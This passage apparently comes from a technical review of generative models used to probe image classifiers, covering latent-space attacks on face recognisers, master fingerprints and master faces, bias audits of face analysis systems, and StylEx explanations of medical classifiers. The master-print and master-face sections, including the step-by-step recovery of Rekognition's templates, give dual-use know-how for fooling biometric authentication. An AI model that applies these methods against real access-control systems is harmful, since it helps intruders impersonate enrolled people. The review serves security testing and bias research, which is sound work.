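The latent search improves quickly because each step can change a whole feature of the face, but then it levels off. The pixel attack starts with visible noise and keeps improving. It beats the latent search on SIM by 10,000 queries and on both measures by 20,000. Na and colleagues suggest combining the two, since their latent search does best early on.

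The table also makes the latent attack look better than it should, because its scores compare the result with the generator's reconstruction of A, while the pixel attack's scores use the original photograph. The encoder, a fast one that Richardson and colleagues built, loses some of the likeness before the attack begins, so an attacker who needs an image that passes for a particular photograph would probably do worse than 0.819. No human raters judged the images, and Na and colleagues note that some were unusable even when the latent distance was small.

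With the company's permission, they then attacked Clarifai's celebrity recogniser, a deployed service that covers more than 10,000 people. Each attack took about 20,000 queries at $0.001 each, so it cost about $20 per image, or $100 for the five random pairs they tried. The average SIM was 0.694 and the average LPIPS was 0.125. On their own model, the attack had reached about the same quality after 500 to 1,000 queries.

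Na and colleagues conclude that Clarifai's service was the more robust of the two. That may be right, but five pairs are too few to say by how much. The number of names may also matter, because a face partway between A and B could match any of thousands of other people, leaving the search less room. The experiment shows that a search using only the top label can run against a commercial product for a modest sum, but not that people would recognise the resulting faces as A.

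The attacker may not need a photograph of B. When Na and colleagues sent 80,000 random StyleGAN faces to their own classifier, it assigned at least one face to 305 of its 307 celebrities, and for 200 of them it was more than 90% confident in at least one face. These images are only starting points, since they may really resemble the celebrity.

### Searching with diffusion models

Recent work of this kind often replaces the GAN with a diffusion model. A diffusion model builds an image over many denoising steps, so an attacker can intervene along the way. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes a method that, after each denoising step, nudges the unfinished image along the target model's gradient towards the wrong label. *NatADiff* (2025) presents a method that steers the image towards the boundary between the true class and the wrong one.

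Another approach is to adjust the noise that the model starts from when it generates an image, much like searching a GAN's latent space. But the gradient then has to be computed back through every denoising step. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) proposes a shortcut that avoids most of this computation. It was tested on 1,179 generated images that ResNet50, a public image classifier, had labelled correctly. After the adjustment, ResNet50 mislabelled most of them.

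Even with better generators, fooling the target still conflicts with keeping the image realistic. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) describes this conflict, which arises because no simple limit on pixel changes can define what looks natural. Song and colleagues faced the same conflict between L₀ and L₂.

Diffusion models have widened the range of images that a tester can search from digits and faces to the everyday objects and animals in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. But the methods that search these models need gradients from the target or a substitute, so they don't solve the problem that Latent-HSJA addresses, which is finding errors with a limited number of queries.

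### Fingerprints that match many people

A search can also look for one input that a system wrongly accepts for many people. Phones with fingerprint sensors are an obvious target. The small sensors read only part of a finger, so the phone stores several partial impressions of it and unlocks if a new reading matches any of them.

In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) used a GAN to search for such a print. Their generator turns 100 numbers into a partial fingerprint, and they searched its latent space with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm.

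1. Draw a set of latent vectors and generate a fingerprint from each.
2. Score each print by the number of people it matches in a training set, according to the commercial matcher VeriFinger 9.0.
3. Keep the best vectors, and work out which of their numbers tend to vary together.
4. Draw the next set from around the best vectors, following the same pattern, and repeat.

A gradient would not help much here even if the matcher provided one, because the score is a count that changes in jumps. Each search ran for three days.

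Bontrager and colleagues had 12 partial fingerprints from each of 720 people. They used half of the people for the search and the other half for testing, and ran a separate search for each false match rate. With a generator trained on similar scans, the print made for a 0.1% rate matched 22.5% of the people in the test half, and the print made for a 1% rate matched 76.7%.

An ordinary print would also match some people by chance. The false match rate, p, applies to a single comparison, but a print has 12 chances to match each person. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p)¹², which is 1.2% at a false match rate of 0.1% and 11.4% at 1%. The DeepMasterPrint made for the 0.1% setting therefore matched about 19 times as many people as an ordinary print would, and the one made for the 1% setting matched about seven times as many.

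Bontrager and colleagues also tried prints on two matchers they hadn't used in the search: Bozorth3, an open-source program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Innovatrics, another licensed product. The table shows the percentage of people matched. The "sensor" print came from a generator trained on electronic scans like those in the test data, and the "ink" print came from one trained on inked fingerprints on paper.

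| False match rate | Ordinary print (calculated) | Bozorth3, sensor | Bozorth3, ink | Innovatrics, sensor | Innovatrics, ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 23.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 11.4 | 31.4 | 89.7 | 25.3 | 10.6 |

The prints transferred unevenly. The ink print did extremely well on Bozorth3 but no better than an ordinary print on Innovatrics. The sensor print kept an advantage on both, which was between two and three times at the two looser settings. Bontrager and colleagues put its advantage on Bozorth3 at about 30 times, but that figure fits only if the baseline is a single comparison. The paper also describes the transferred prints inconsistently, as optimised for a false match rate of 0.01% in the text and 1% in a caption.

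In *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints*, Charity, Memon and colleagues (2022) later attacked VeriFinger 12.0 using the same fingerprint collection. They replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, because the autoencoder produced better prints. At a false match rate of 0.1%, one optimised print matched 17.9% of unseen people on average.

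They also built sets of ten prints. One method removed people from the training pool once a print had matched them, so the next search focused on the rest. The other rewarded each print for matching a different group of people than earlier prints had. The sets matched 33.1% and 40.9% of people respectively, compared with 6.8% for ten random prints from the same generator.

The random prints provide a rough check on the calculated baseline. Ten prints and 12 impressions make 120 comparisons, for which the formula gives 11.3%. Charity and colleagues observed 6.8%, probably because errors on the same finger tend to occur together. If so, the baseline for an ordinary print is somewhat below 1.2%, and the advantage of an optimised one is somewhat larger than calculated.

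Stricter matching removes most of the danger. At a false match rate of 0.01%, even the sets of ten prints matched only about 2.5% of people. Many phones also allow fewer than ten attempts. *PrintListener* (2024), which studies an attack based on the sound of a finger's friction, uses sets of five prints because smartphones often permit five tries. It makes its synthetic prints without a GAN, by repeatedly altering real ones through hill-climbing.

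Bontrager and colleagues and Charity and colleagues compared image files using matching software rather than testing phones, so they didn't have to make a physical fake or get it past a sensor. Evidence on current fingerprint readers is scarce, although the generators have advanced. *Intra-finger Variability of Diffusion-based Latent Fingerprint Generation* (2026) examines GenPrint, a diffusion model that can imitate fingerprints left on 40 kinds of surface, and reports that such models are prone to hallucinations, which make it hard to keep the same finger's identity across images. That would hamper a tester who needs several impressions of one invented finger, but it would matter less for a master print, which doesn't have to represent any particular finger.

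### The dispute over master faces

A master print works because a phone sensor reads only a small part of a fingerprint. Face recognition doesn't rely on such partial readings, so the claim that a few generated faces could match much of the population attracted wide attention. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, searched StyleGAN's latent space with an evolutionary algorithm, using a small neural network to predict which candidates were worth scoring. After finding each face, they removed the people it matched and searched again using those who remained.

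They targeted three openly available face recognition models, Dlib, FaceNet and SphereFace. With nine faces, they matched between 44% and 64% of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs. They concluded that face authentication was "extremely vulnerable".

However, Shmelkin and colleagues scored those nine faces with the same models and on the same people that the search had used. They also ran a fairer test, making a single face using 4,038 people and scoring it on 1,711 others. It matched between 17% and 22% of them. For FaceNet and SphereFace, they had set the threshold so that an ordinary face would match only about 0.1% of people.

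In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) then tested the published faces, along with those of another research group, on six newer research models. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the faces matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as ordinary faces would. They did no better on LFW, even though they were made using much of LFW. Most of the drop is therefore due to the change of model rather than the change of people.

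Terhörst and colleagues add a theoretical argument that master faces will become less effective as recognition improves. A recognition model converts each face into a template, a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and treats nearby points as the same person. If a model separated everyone perfectly, the number of people who fit on the sphere would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number one face could match would grow only as the cube of that number. The best possible face would match 12.5% of people in two dimensions, 7.5% in three, and a negligible share in the 512 dimensions common in practice. The researchers calculated the values for three to ten dimensions and extrapolated from there, so the result only indicates scale. The argument also assumes perfect separation, but master faces exploit places where a model separates people badly.

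The two sides had tested different attackers. A face made for one model is nearly useless against another, but that doesn't show what an attacker with access to a newer model could do. The original group tested this case in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022). They ran the search directly against MagFace and two versions of ElasticFace, all of which Terhörst and colleagues had also tested. Nine faces matched between 6% and 9% of LFW, far below the earlier 44% to 64% but well above the roughly 0.9% that nine ordinary faces would match.

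These figures again come from the people used in the search. In a separate test on a more racially diverse collection, Friedlander and colleagues scored the faces on people the search hadn't used. Nine faces matched 14.7% of these people on MagFace and between 6% and 7% on the ElasticFace models. The thresholds were looser in this test, so nine ordinary faces would have matched roughly 3.5% on MagFace and 2.7% on ElasticFace. The weakness is therefore smaller in newer models, but the faces still match people at a few times the chance rate.

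### Renting the target's matcher

Access to the target's model may be fairly easy to get. Many companies build their face recognition on a commercial service such as Amazon Rekognition, and often disclose which one. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, point out that an attacker can buy the same service. They tested the idea on CompareFaces, the part of Rekognition that returns a similarity score for two photographs.

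They didn't search a GAN's latent space, which they argue often gives poor solutions. Instead, they worked with the templates.

1. Send CompareFaces many pairs of face images and convert the scores into the angles between their templates.
2. Compute a set of points with the same angles between them. If A is the matrix of true templates, the scores give S = AᵀA. Any L with LᵀL = S equals RA, where R is an unknown rotation. The attacker therefore has the templates in the right arrangement, though turned by an unknown amount.
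3. Place 93,431 people's faces in this arrangement and choose the few points that have the most people nearby. The rotation doesn't matter, because it leaves all distances unchanged.
4. Reconstruct a face image for each chosen point.

The scores cost about $100. With a false match rate of 0.1% and five attempts, the resulting faces matched 1.4% of the images in LFW, compared with 0.5% for random faces. Across all settings, they matched between 1.75 and 6.57 times as many images as random faces did. The highest ratio is based on very few matches, because it comes from the strictest setting, where the faces matched only 0.046% of images.

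Buying access to the service made a difference. Faces that Paik and colleagues made using a different model matched 0.4% of LFW when tried on CompareFaces under the same conditions, slightly less than random faces did. On a second collection, they matched about twice as many people as random faces did, so transfer isn't always as poor as Terhörst and colleagues found.

A match rate of around 1% is a small threat to one person's account, but a larger one when a system compares each visitor with everyone on a list. If a set of faces matches a random person with probability ρ, it matches at least one of N enrolled people with probability 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ. At a false match rate of 0.01%, a set of five faces made for CompareFaces had a ρ of 0.143%, compared with 0.049% for random faces. For a door that admits 1,000 people, the generated faces would have a 76% chance of getting in, compared with 39%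 for the random faces. A door with that many users would need a stricter threshold even without the attack.

Paik and colleagues used the real commercial matcher, but they set the thresholds themselves, worked with public photographs and did not attack a live deployment. Their images were also digital, whereas an attacker at a real door would have to show a face to a camera. As a defence, they suggest adding random noise to the scores the service returns, which would distort the attacker's map of the templates. They have not yet measured how much noise this would take.

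## How do synthetic faces measure bias in face analysis systems?

Testers measure bias by sorting many faces into groups and comparing how often a face analysis system errs on each group. They can use photographs of real people, or generate faces that differ in one respect, such as skin tone, and see whether the errors change. Studies using these two approaches have reached different conclusions about why gender classifiers do badly on darker-skinned women. Most studies that use generative models have tested research systems, though two published in 2026 also tested commercial products.

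### The photographs in Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested deployed gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, querying them in April and May 2017. They used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament and very different typical skin tones. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru divided the people into two groups, the three lighter types and the three darker types.

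The table shows the percentage of each group that the classifiers assigned to the wrong gender.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

(The paper labels its accuracy figures "positive predictive value", but the numbers only add up as the share of each group classified correctly.)

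The European portraits tended to be sharper, so image quality might have explained the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru separately analyzed the South African portraits, which were of good quality and varied widely in skin tone. Error rates for darker-skinned women in this group were between 23.8% and 36.0%, while no classifier got more than 1.6% of lighter-skinned men or women wrong. They also warned that darker skin alone might not be the cause, because it could correlate with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

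### Skin tone or hair?

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) at IBM Research followed up that warning by testing their own company's Watson classifier. They rebuilt the collection of portraits and ran it through the August 2018 version of Watson, which classified gender correctly for 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other group.

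Muthukumar and colleagues then lightened the skin in the photographs. They adjusted the colours directly rather than with a GAN, because the GANs of the time had learned from celebrity photographs and tended to change other features too. With the simpler of their two methods, the classifier's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by no more than 0.1 for 86.6% of darker-skinned women. They concluded that skin type had a minimal effect. But the effect is hard to call minimal with their more realistic method, which corrected the classifier's answer for nine of the 212 women. The classifier had originally misclassified fewer than 40 of them, so lightening the skin fixed about a quarter of the errors.

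Hair length looked like a better explanation. By the study's count, 72% of the darker-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the lighter-skinned women, and the classifier did worse on women with short hair in both groups.

| Women | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned | 75% correct | 92% correct |
| Lighter-skinned | 90% correct | 99.5% correct |

Hair length can't explain the whole gap in these figures, because accuracy was lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women at either length. If only 46% of darker-skinned women had worn short hair, their overall accuracy would have risen from about 80% to 84%, still well below the roughly 95% that the table implies for lighter-skinned women. Hair length would then account for less than a third of the gap. This estimate is rough because the table doesn't quite match the paper's overall accuracy figures.

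Muthukumar and colleagues also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to remove the hair, and the gap remained. One of these classifiers was correct for 66.3% of darker-skinned women and 80.6% of lighter-skinned women. They took this as evidence against the hair explanation and pointed to lips, eyes, cheeks and makeup instead. However, a classifier trained without hair has to rely on other features, so its errors are weak evidence about a commercial classifier that can use hair.

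### Generating matched faces

Muthukumar and colleagues had no convincing way to change someone's hair while keeping the rest of the picture the same, but StyleGAN2 made this possible. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call the use of found photographs "observational" and instead propose an experimental method that changes chosen attributes and holds the others constant.

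1. **Find a direction for each attribute.** Generate 5,000 faces and ask people to rate their skin colour, hair length, gender and other attributes. For each attribute, fit a linear model that predicts the rating from the latent vector. The direction n in which the prediction rises fastest becomes the direction for that attribute.
2. **Remove the overlap between directions.** Shortening the hair along its own direction also made faces look more masculine. For two attributes, the correction is v_hair = n_hair − [(n_hair · n_gender) / (n_gender · n_gender)] n_gender. A step along v_hair changes the predicted hair length but not the predicted gender. This is orthogonalisation, and the full method does it for all the attributes together.
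3. **Generate a grid.** Take a random latent vector and move it to a point z₀ where the models for skin, hair and gender are all neutral. Then generate G(z₀ + a·v_skin + b·v_hair + c·v_gender), with a low and a high value for each of a, b and c. The result is eight versions of a face, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Balakrishnan and colleagues call such a grid a transect.
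4. **Ask people what the images show.** Human ratings of the finished images serve as the ground truth, whatever the generator was supposed to produce. In one grid, people saw a man where the settings called for a woman.
5. **Compare the classifier's answers with the ratings**, and fit a regression to find which attributes go with errors.

The regression is needed because the edits are imperfect. If p is the probability that the classifier is wrong about a face, the model is

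log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ

Each xⱼ is 1 if the face has a given attribute, such as short hair or a beard, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βⱼ is the change in the log odds of an error when that attribute is present and the other 16 in the model stay the same. It measures a causal effect only if the effects are roughly additive, the model includes every attribute that matters, and none of the other attributes is caused by the one in question.

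Balakrishnan and colleagues made 1,000 grids, containing 8,000 images in total. Five people rated each of these images, and each of the first 5,000 faces, on eight scales. The resulting 520,000 annotations took around ten hours and cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each. After removing images that looked fake or ambiguous, along with those of children and teenagers, the researchers had 5,335 adult faces to analyse.

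### What the grids showed

All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services, which sells Rekognition. They trained two gender classifiers instead of testing Rekognition or any other product, using CelebA for one and FairFace, which is more demographically balanced, for the other. They explained that commercial systems can change without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce, and that their own models already showed the Gender Shades pattern on a rebuilt set of the parliamentary portraits. Both reasons are reasonable, but the second shows only that the error rates were similar, and a commercial classifier could produce similar errors from different causes.

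Skin tone had no consistent effect on error rates for the generated faces. Among women with long hair, for example, error rates for lighter and darker skin did not differ significantly. Both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, and the regression also found effects of gender, age, makeup and facial hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues think that the bias Gender Shades reported against darker-skinned women was actually a bias related to hair length. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) also names hairstyle as a main cause of lower accuracy on women, in both gender classification and face recognition.

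The finding about skin tone is less secure than the one about hair. When Balakrishnan and colleagues changed a darker-skinned man's face into a woman's, the generator tended to add earrings. They noticed this only after collecting the ratings, so the regression couldn't correct for it. A classifier that treats earrings as a sign of a woman would do unusually well on these faces, which could hide a real effect of skin tone. The generator also tended to add beards when it lengthened men's hair, which may be why long hair didn't raise the error rate for men. Earrings can be added to the list of rated attributes, but the method depends on someone noticing them first. Other approaches, such as StylEx, search for the influential attributes instead of starting from a list.

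### Two measurements of bias

The two methods conflict less than Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest when they describe them as fundamentally at odds about what causes the errors. Gender Shades measured how often three products misclassified the women in six parliaments, and those error rates are correct whatever caused them. A woman whom a classifier labels male is also no better off if the cause was her hair rather than her skin tone. The experiment tests how the result would change if the same face had different skin, which matters most to a developer choosing a remedy. The developer needs more training photographs of darker-skinned women if skin tone is the cause, or of short-haired women and long-haired men of every race if the cause is hair.

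Editing skin tone in a finished image also misses how skin tone affects the photograph itself. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better. A person with darker skin may therefore get a worse photograph, which may lead to a wrong answer. A generator that turns a well-lit pale face into a well-lit dark one doesn't test for this problem.

A classifier can give consistent answers when the sex of a face is edited and still have different error rates for men and women. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to change the apparent sex of people in real photographs, then trained a classifier for blond hair to give the same answer before and after the edit. The share of edited pairs with conflicting answers fell from 10.3% to 2.5%. But on ordinary photographs, the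 largest gap in error rates between men and women with the same true hair colour rose from 47.1 to 51.0 percentage points. Classifiers for smiling showed the same pattern, with much smaller gaps.

Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which the edit does not change even though they differ on average between men and women. A classifier can rely on hair length, pass the test with edited faces and still treat men and women differently. All the classifiers were the researchers' own research models.

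### The generator's own bias

A generator learns from its training data which faces are common. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that StyleGAN2 mostly produced white-looking faces because its training photographs were skewed towards them, so they had to steer it towards other faces. Diffusion models still have this problem. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight publicly available text-to-image models. For six of the models, more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. Young Black women made up about 1.3% of the output, a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce.

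The wording of the prompt also mattered, because asking for a sad or fearful person shifted the output towards white, middle-aged men. A tester who generates happy and sad faces to see how a system handles expressions would therefore also be comparing groups that differ in race, age and gender.

Generating more faces of the missing groups corrects their share of the dataset but may not make the faces within each group varied enough. *SynthFaces* (2026), which presents a large dataset balanced by age, race and gender, acknowledges that its generators limit the diversity within each group. If a generator can produce only a narrow range of faces for older Black women, a thousand of those images test a face analysis system less thoroughly than a thousand images of a group whose faces it can vary more.

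Editing is also unreliable. Jung and colleagues had five people check each edit, and kept only 230 of 720 from one collection and 144 of 632 from another. This checking makes the tests more trustworthy but limits their size.

### From gender classification to face recognition

Face recognition raises a new difficulty, because a tester needs to know whether two images show the same person and a generated face belongs to nobody. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, had people judge whether the faces matched. They used EG3D, a GAN that can turn a head to a chosen angle, to make 100 sets of six matched faces, with one man and one woman of each apparent race (white, Black and East Asian). They then varied each face's pose, lighting, expression and age, which gave 10,200 images and 48,000 pairs. Nine people rated each pair, and Liang and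 colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the other five. Including ratings of single images, the study collected 555,000 annotations.

The tests covered three public research models and no commercial product. All three models made the fewest errors on white men and women. One did much worse on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when the age changed.

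This result differs from the earlier one on skin tone, but the experiments differ too. The faces varied in race, including facial structure, and the task was recognition. The labeling method also changed, which could matter. In 2020, Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided using a classifier to label the faces from which they learned their attribute directions, since its biases could leak into the edits. Liang and colleagues used one for race and gender, though they had people check the resulting images. They also couldn't ensure that the raters came from different parts of the world, and people are generally better at telling apart faces from their own group.

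In later work, *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj (2025) used StyleGAN3, a GAN, to create identities and a diffusion model to vary them, producing 10,000 faces in five balanced groups for testing research models. Reaj attributes 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, whereas Liang and colleagues had found that lighting mattered less than pose or expression. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a review of synthetic face data, listed datasets dedicated to assessing bias as something researchers had yet to explore.

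### Tests of commercial products

Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to deployed systems using *Counterface*, a dataset that first appeared in a 2024 preprint. They tested the face comparison services of Amazon Rekognition and Face++, along with four open-source models. The dataset has 11,821 image pairs, and each pair shows a generated face with and without one of 20 attributes, such as sunglasses or a beard. It covers men and women in four ethnic groups, with 75 pairs for nearly every combination of attribute, gender and ethnic group.

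To avoid the cost of human checking, Ramesh and colleagues used other AI models to reject bad edits. Of the 26,733 pairs that looked natural and had the intended change, more than half failed because something else had also changed. When the researchers restored those pairs, the error rates of all six systems rose for most combinations. A tester who skips this check will therefore blame the intended edit, such as sunglasses, for errors caused by other changes to the face.

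The table shows the percentage of times Rekognition failed to recognise the two images as the same person, at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Group | Sunglasses | Face mask | Shoulder-length hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian men | 24.0 | 13.3 | 28.0 |
| East Asian women | 29.3 | 18.7 | 12.0 |
| Black men | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| Black women | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Indian men | 2.7 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Indian women | 2.7 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
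| White men | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| White women | 2.7 | 14.7 | 0.0 |

Sunglasses caused 18 failures in 75 pairs for East Asian men and two in 75 for white men, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Making the skin lighter or darker caused no errors in Rekognition for any group and had only small effects on the other systems. The result for East Asian women is doubtful because the model that checked their skin tone was right only 46.7% of the time.

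It is less clear that Rekognition itself caused the failures on East Asian faces, because an editing model that distorts those faces more than others would produce the same pattern. Ramesh and colleagues didn't use face recognition to check that each edit preserved the person's identity, since that would have favoured faces the checking system recognises easily. For 95% of the pairs in their survey, most raters agreed that the person was the same. Agreement with the automatic checks on the edits themselves was lower, with at least one rater agreeing for 84% of the accepted pairs but a majority for only 63%.

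The low error rates for Black men also need careful interpretation. Every pair in the dataset shows the same person, so the test can't measure how often a system confuses two different people. A system that is poor at telling Black men apart would rarely fail to match two pictures of the same man, so it would score well on this test despite making many false matches. Liang and colleagues included pairs of different people, so they could measure both kinds of error, but they tested only research models.

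In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five general-purpose AI models that accept images. These included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial products that newer versions have since replaced. The researchers used another Google model to edit 48 photographs of people at work, changing only the face and keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. They made ten versions of each photograph, with different combinations of race and gender.

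In one task, Chen and colleagues showed the models two versions of a photograph and asked them to pick the person who appeared to earn more, the one who appeared better educated, or the one the user would feel more comfortable approaching. These questions have no right answer, so the test measured preferences rather than errors. The researchers presented each pair twice, in opposite orders, and discarded 19.2% of comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. The models favoured men on income, often ranking Black women last, but favoured women when asked whom to approach. An audit that used only one of these questions could therefore have been misleading about which gender the models prefer.

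## How can a generator show which image features a classifier relies on?

Grids of matched faces can test only the attributes that someone has listed. With X-rays or photographs of moles, even a specialist may not know what to list, because a classifier can respond to details that doctors ignore. Researchers can instead have a generator alter images until the classifier's answer changes, and then ask people what is different.

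Generators used this way have shown that skin cancer classifiers, including one from a consumer app, respond to the tint of a photograph. But a generator often changes several features at once, so each finding needs a separate check. Most versions of the method also need the classifier's parameters, which companies often won't share.

### Training the generator around the classifier

The usual tool for explaining an image classifier is a heatmap, which marks the regions that most affected the answer. A heatmap can mark a cat's eye, but it can't show whether the eye's size, colour or shape mattered. A counterfactual image, which is an altered version of the original, can show this. For example, if enlarging the pupils lowers the score for "cat", then pupil size affects the answer. The change has to be visible, unlike the faint noise of a pixel attack, and ideally it affects only one feature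 rather than turning the whole cat into a dog.

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues at Google introduced StylEx, a method for making such images, in *Explaining in Style* (2021). It adjusts individual style settings in StyleGAN2. An ordinary StyleGAN2 may never learn the small details that decide a classifier's answer, because its training doesn't involve the classifier. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in training.

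1. An encoder E converts a real image x into a latent vector, and the classifier C scores the same image.
2. The generator G takes both the vector and the score, computes its style settings from them, and produces a reconstruction, x′ = G(E(x), C(x)).
3. The discriminator judges whether x′ looks real, and the classifier scores x′.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and generator to lower the total loss. The classifier itself stays fixed.

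The loss has four terms:

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is the ordinary GAN loss.
- L_reg is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the image changing at a steady rate as the latent vector moves.
- L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁ keeps the reconstruction close to the original in its pixels, its visible appearance and its latent vector.
- L_cls = D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)] measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the two images differ. It is zero when they are the same.

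L_cls penalises the generator for changing the classifier's answer, which is the opposite of what AdvGAN's fooling term does. To keep L_cls low, the generator has to reproduce whatever details the classifier uses, even tiny ones that hardly affect the other loss terms.

### Ranking the features with AttFind

Once the generator is trained, a procedure called AttFind looks for the style settings that most affect the classifier's output. To find which settings push images towards a class y, it starts with images that the classifier assigns to other classes.

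1. Take each image x and each style setting s, shift the setting up and then down, and generate an altered image x̃ each time.
2. Record the effect, Δ[x, s, d] = C_y(x̃) − C_y(x), where d is the direction of the shift and C_y is the classifier's raw score for class y, before conversion to a probability.
3. Average the effects over all the images. Ignore any setting that raises the average score in both directions, since its effect is inconsistent.
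4. Add the setting and direction with the largest average effect to the list.
5. Remove every image whose score rose by more than a threshold t with this one change.

AttFind then repeats the process on the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough. Suppose an age classifier labels three faces "young" and the threshold is 1.0. The table shows how much two changes raise the score for "old".

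| Change | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add glasses | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Make the eyebrows grey | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

AttFind picks the glasses and removes faces 1 and 2. Only face 3 remains for the next pass, so AttFind picks the eyebrows. Removing images this way reveals features that matter for a minority of images and that a simple ranking by average effect might place low on the list.

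AttFind identifies style settings by number, so people have to work out what each one does. In a user study, participants saw two examples of a setting's effect and then picked a third example from a pair. They were right 91.6% to 98.3% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing. Everyone who described the top setting for the age classifier used the word "glasses".

The next table shows the percentage of 1,000 images for which changing up to ten features reversed the classification. Both columns show results from AttFind, but only the second uses a generator trained with the classifier. All the classifiers tested were research models.

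| Classifier | Ordinary StyleGAN2 | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent gender | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Apparent age | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Cat or dog | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9 | 66.7 |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Retinal swelling caused by diabetes | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retinas. The generator trained without it produced only healthy retinas, so AttFind had no signs of disease to vary. A failure to find influential features with that generator would therefore have revealed nothing about the classifier. The figures for cats and dogs are low because the two animals differ in many ways. Changing 40 features reversed the classifier's answer for 94% of those images.

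### Eyeliner and haemoglobin

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks across three kinds of medical image. They retrained all the classifiers themselves, following earlier research, so they did not test a deployed product. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists examined the top features and suggested explanations for them.

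The table gives one feature for each task. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Image | Prediction | AUC (%) | Feature that raised the prediction | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 87.3 | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 79.1 | Thicker eyeliner | Suspected confounder |
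| Front of the eye | High long-term blood sugar | 70.2 | Paler eyelid edge | Possible new sign |
| Retina | Smoker | 70.8 | Wider veins | Known association |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 77.8 | Narrower small arteries | Known association |
| Retina | Male | 93.9 | More visible vessels behind the retina | Opposite of earlier findings |
| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 96.9 | Enlarged left side of the heart | Known sign |
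| Chest X-ray | Black | 96.1 | Lower collarbones | Suspected confounder |

The known signs show that the method can find features that matter. Lang and colleagues aimed to use classifiers with an AUC of roughly 80% or more, to be sure each had learned something relevant. But two of the eight, those for smoking and blood sugar, reached only about 70%, so the features they rely on don't predict either one very well.

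Eyeliner is the clearest example of a feature nobody would have listed in advance. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the eyeliner feature was also associated with a higher predicted probability that the person was female. The panel therefore suspected that the classifier used make-up as a clue to the patient's sex. If so, it might do worse on women who don't wear make-up.

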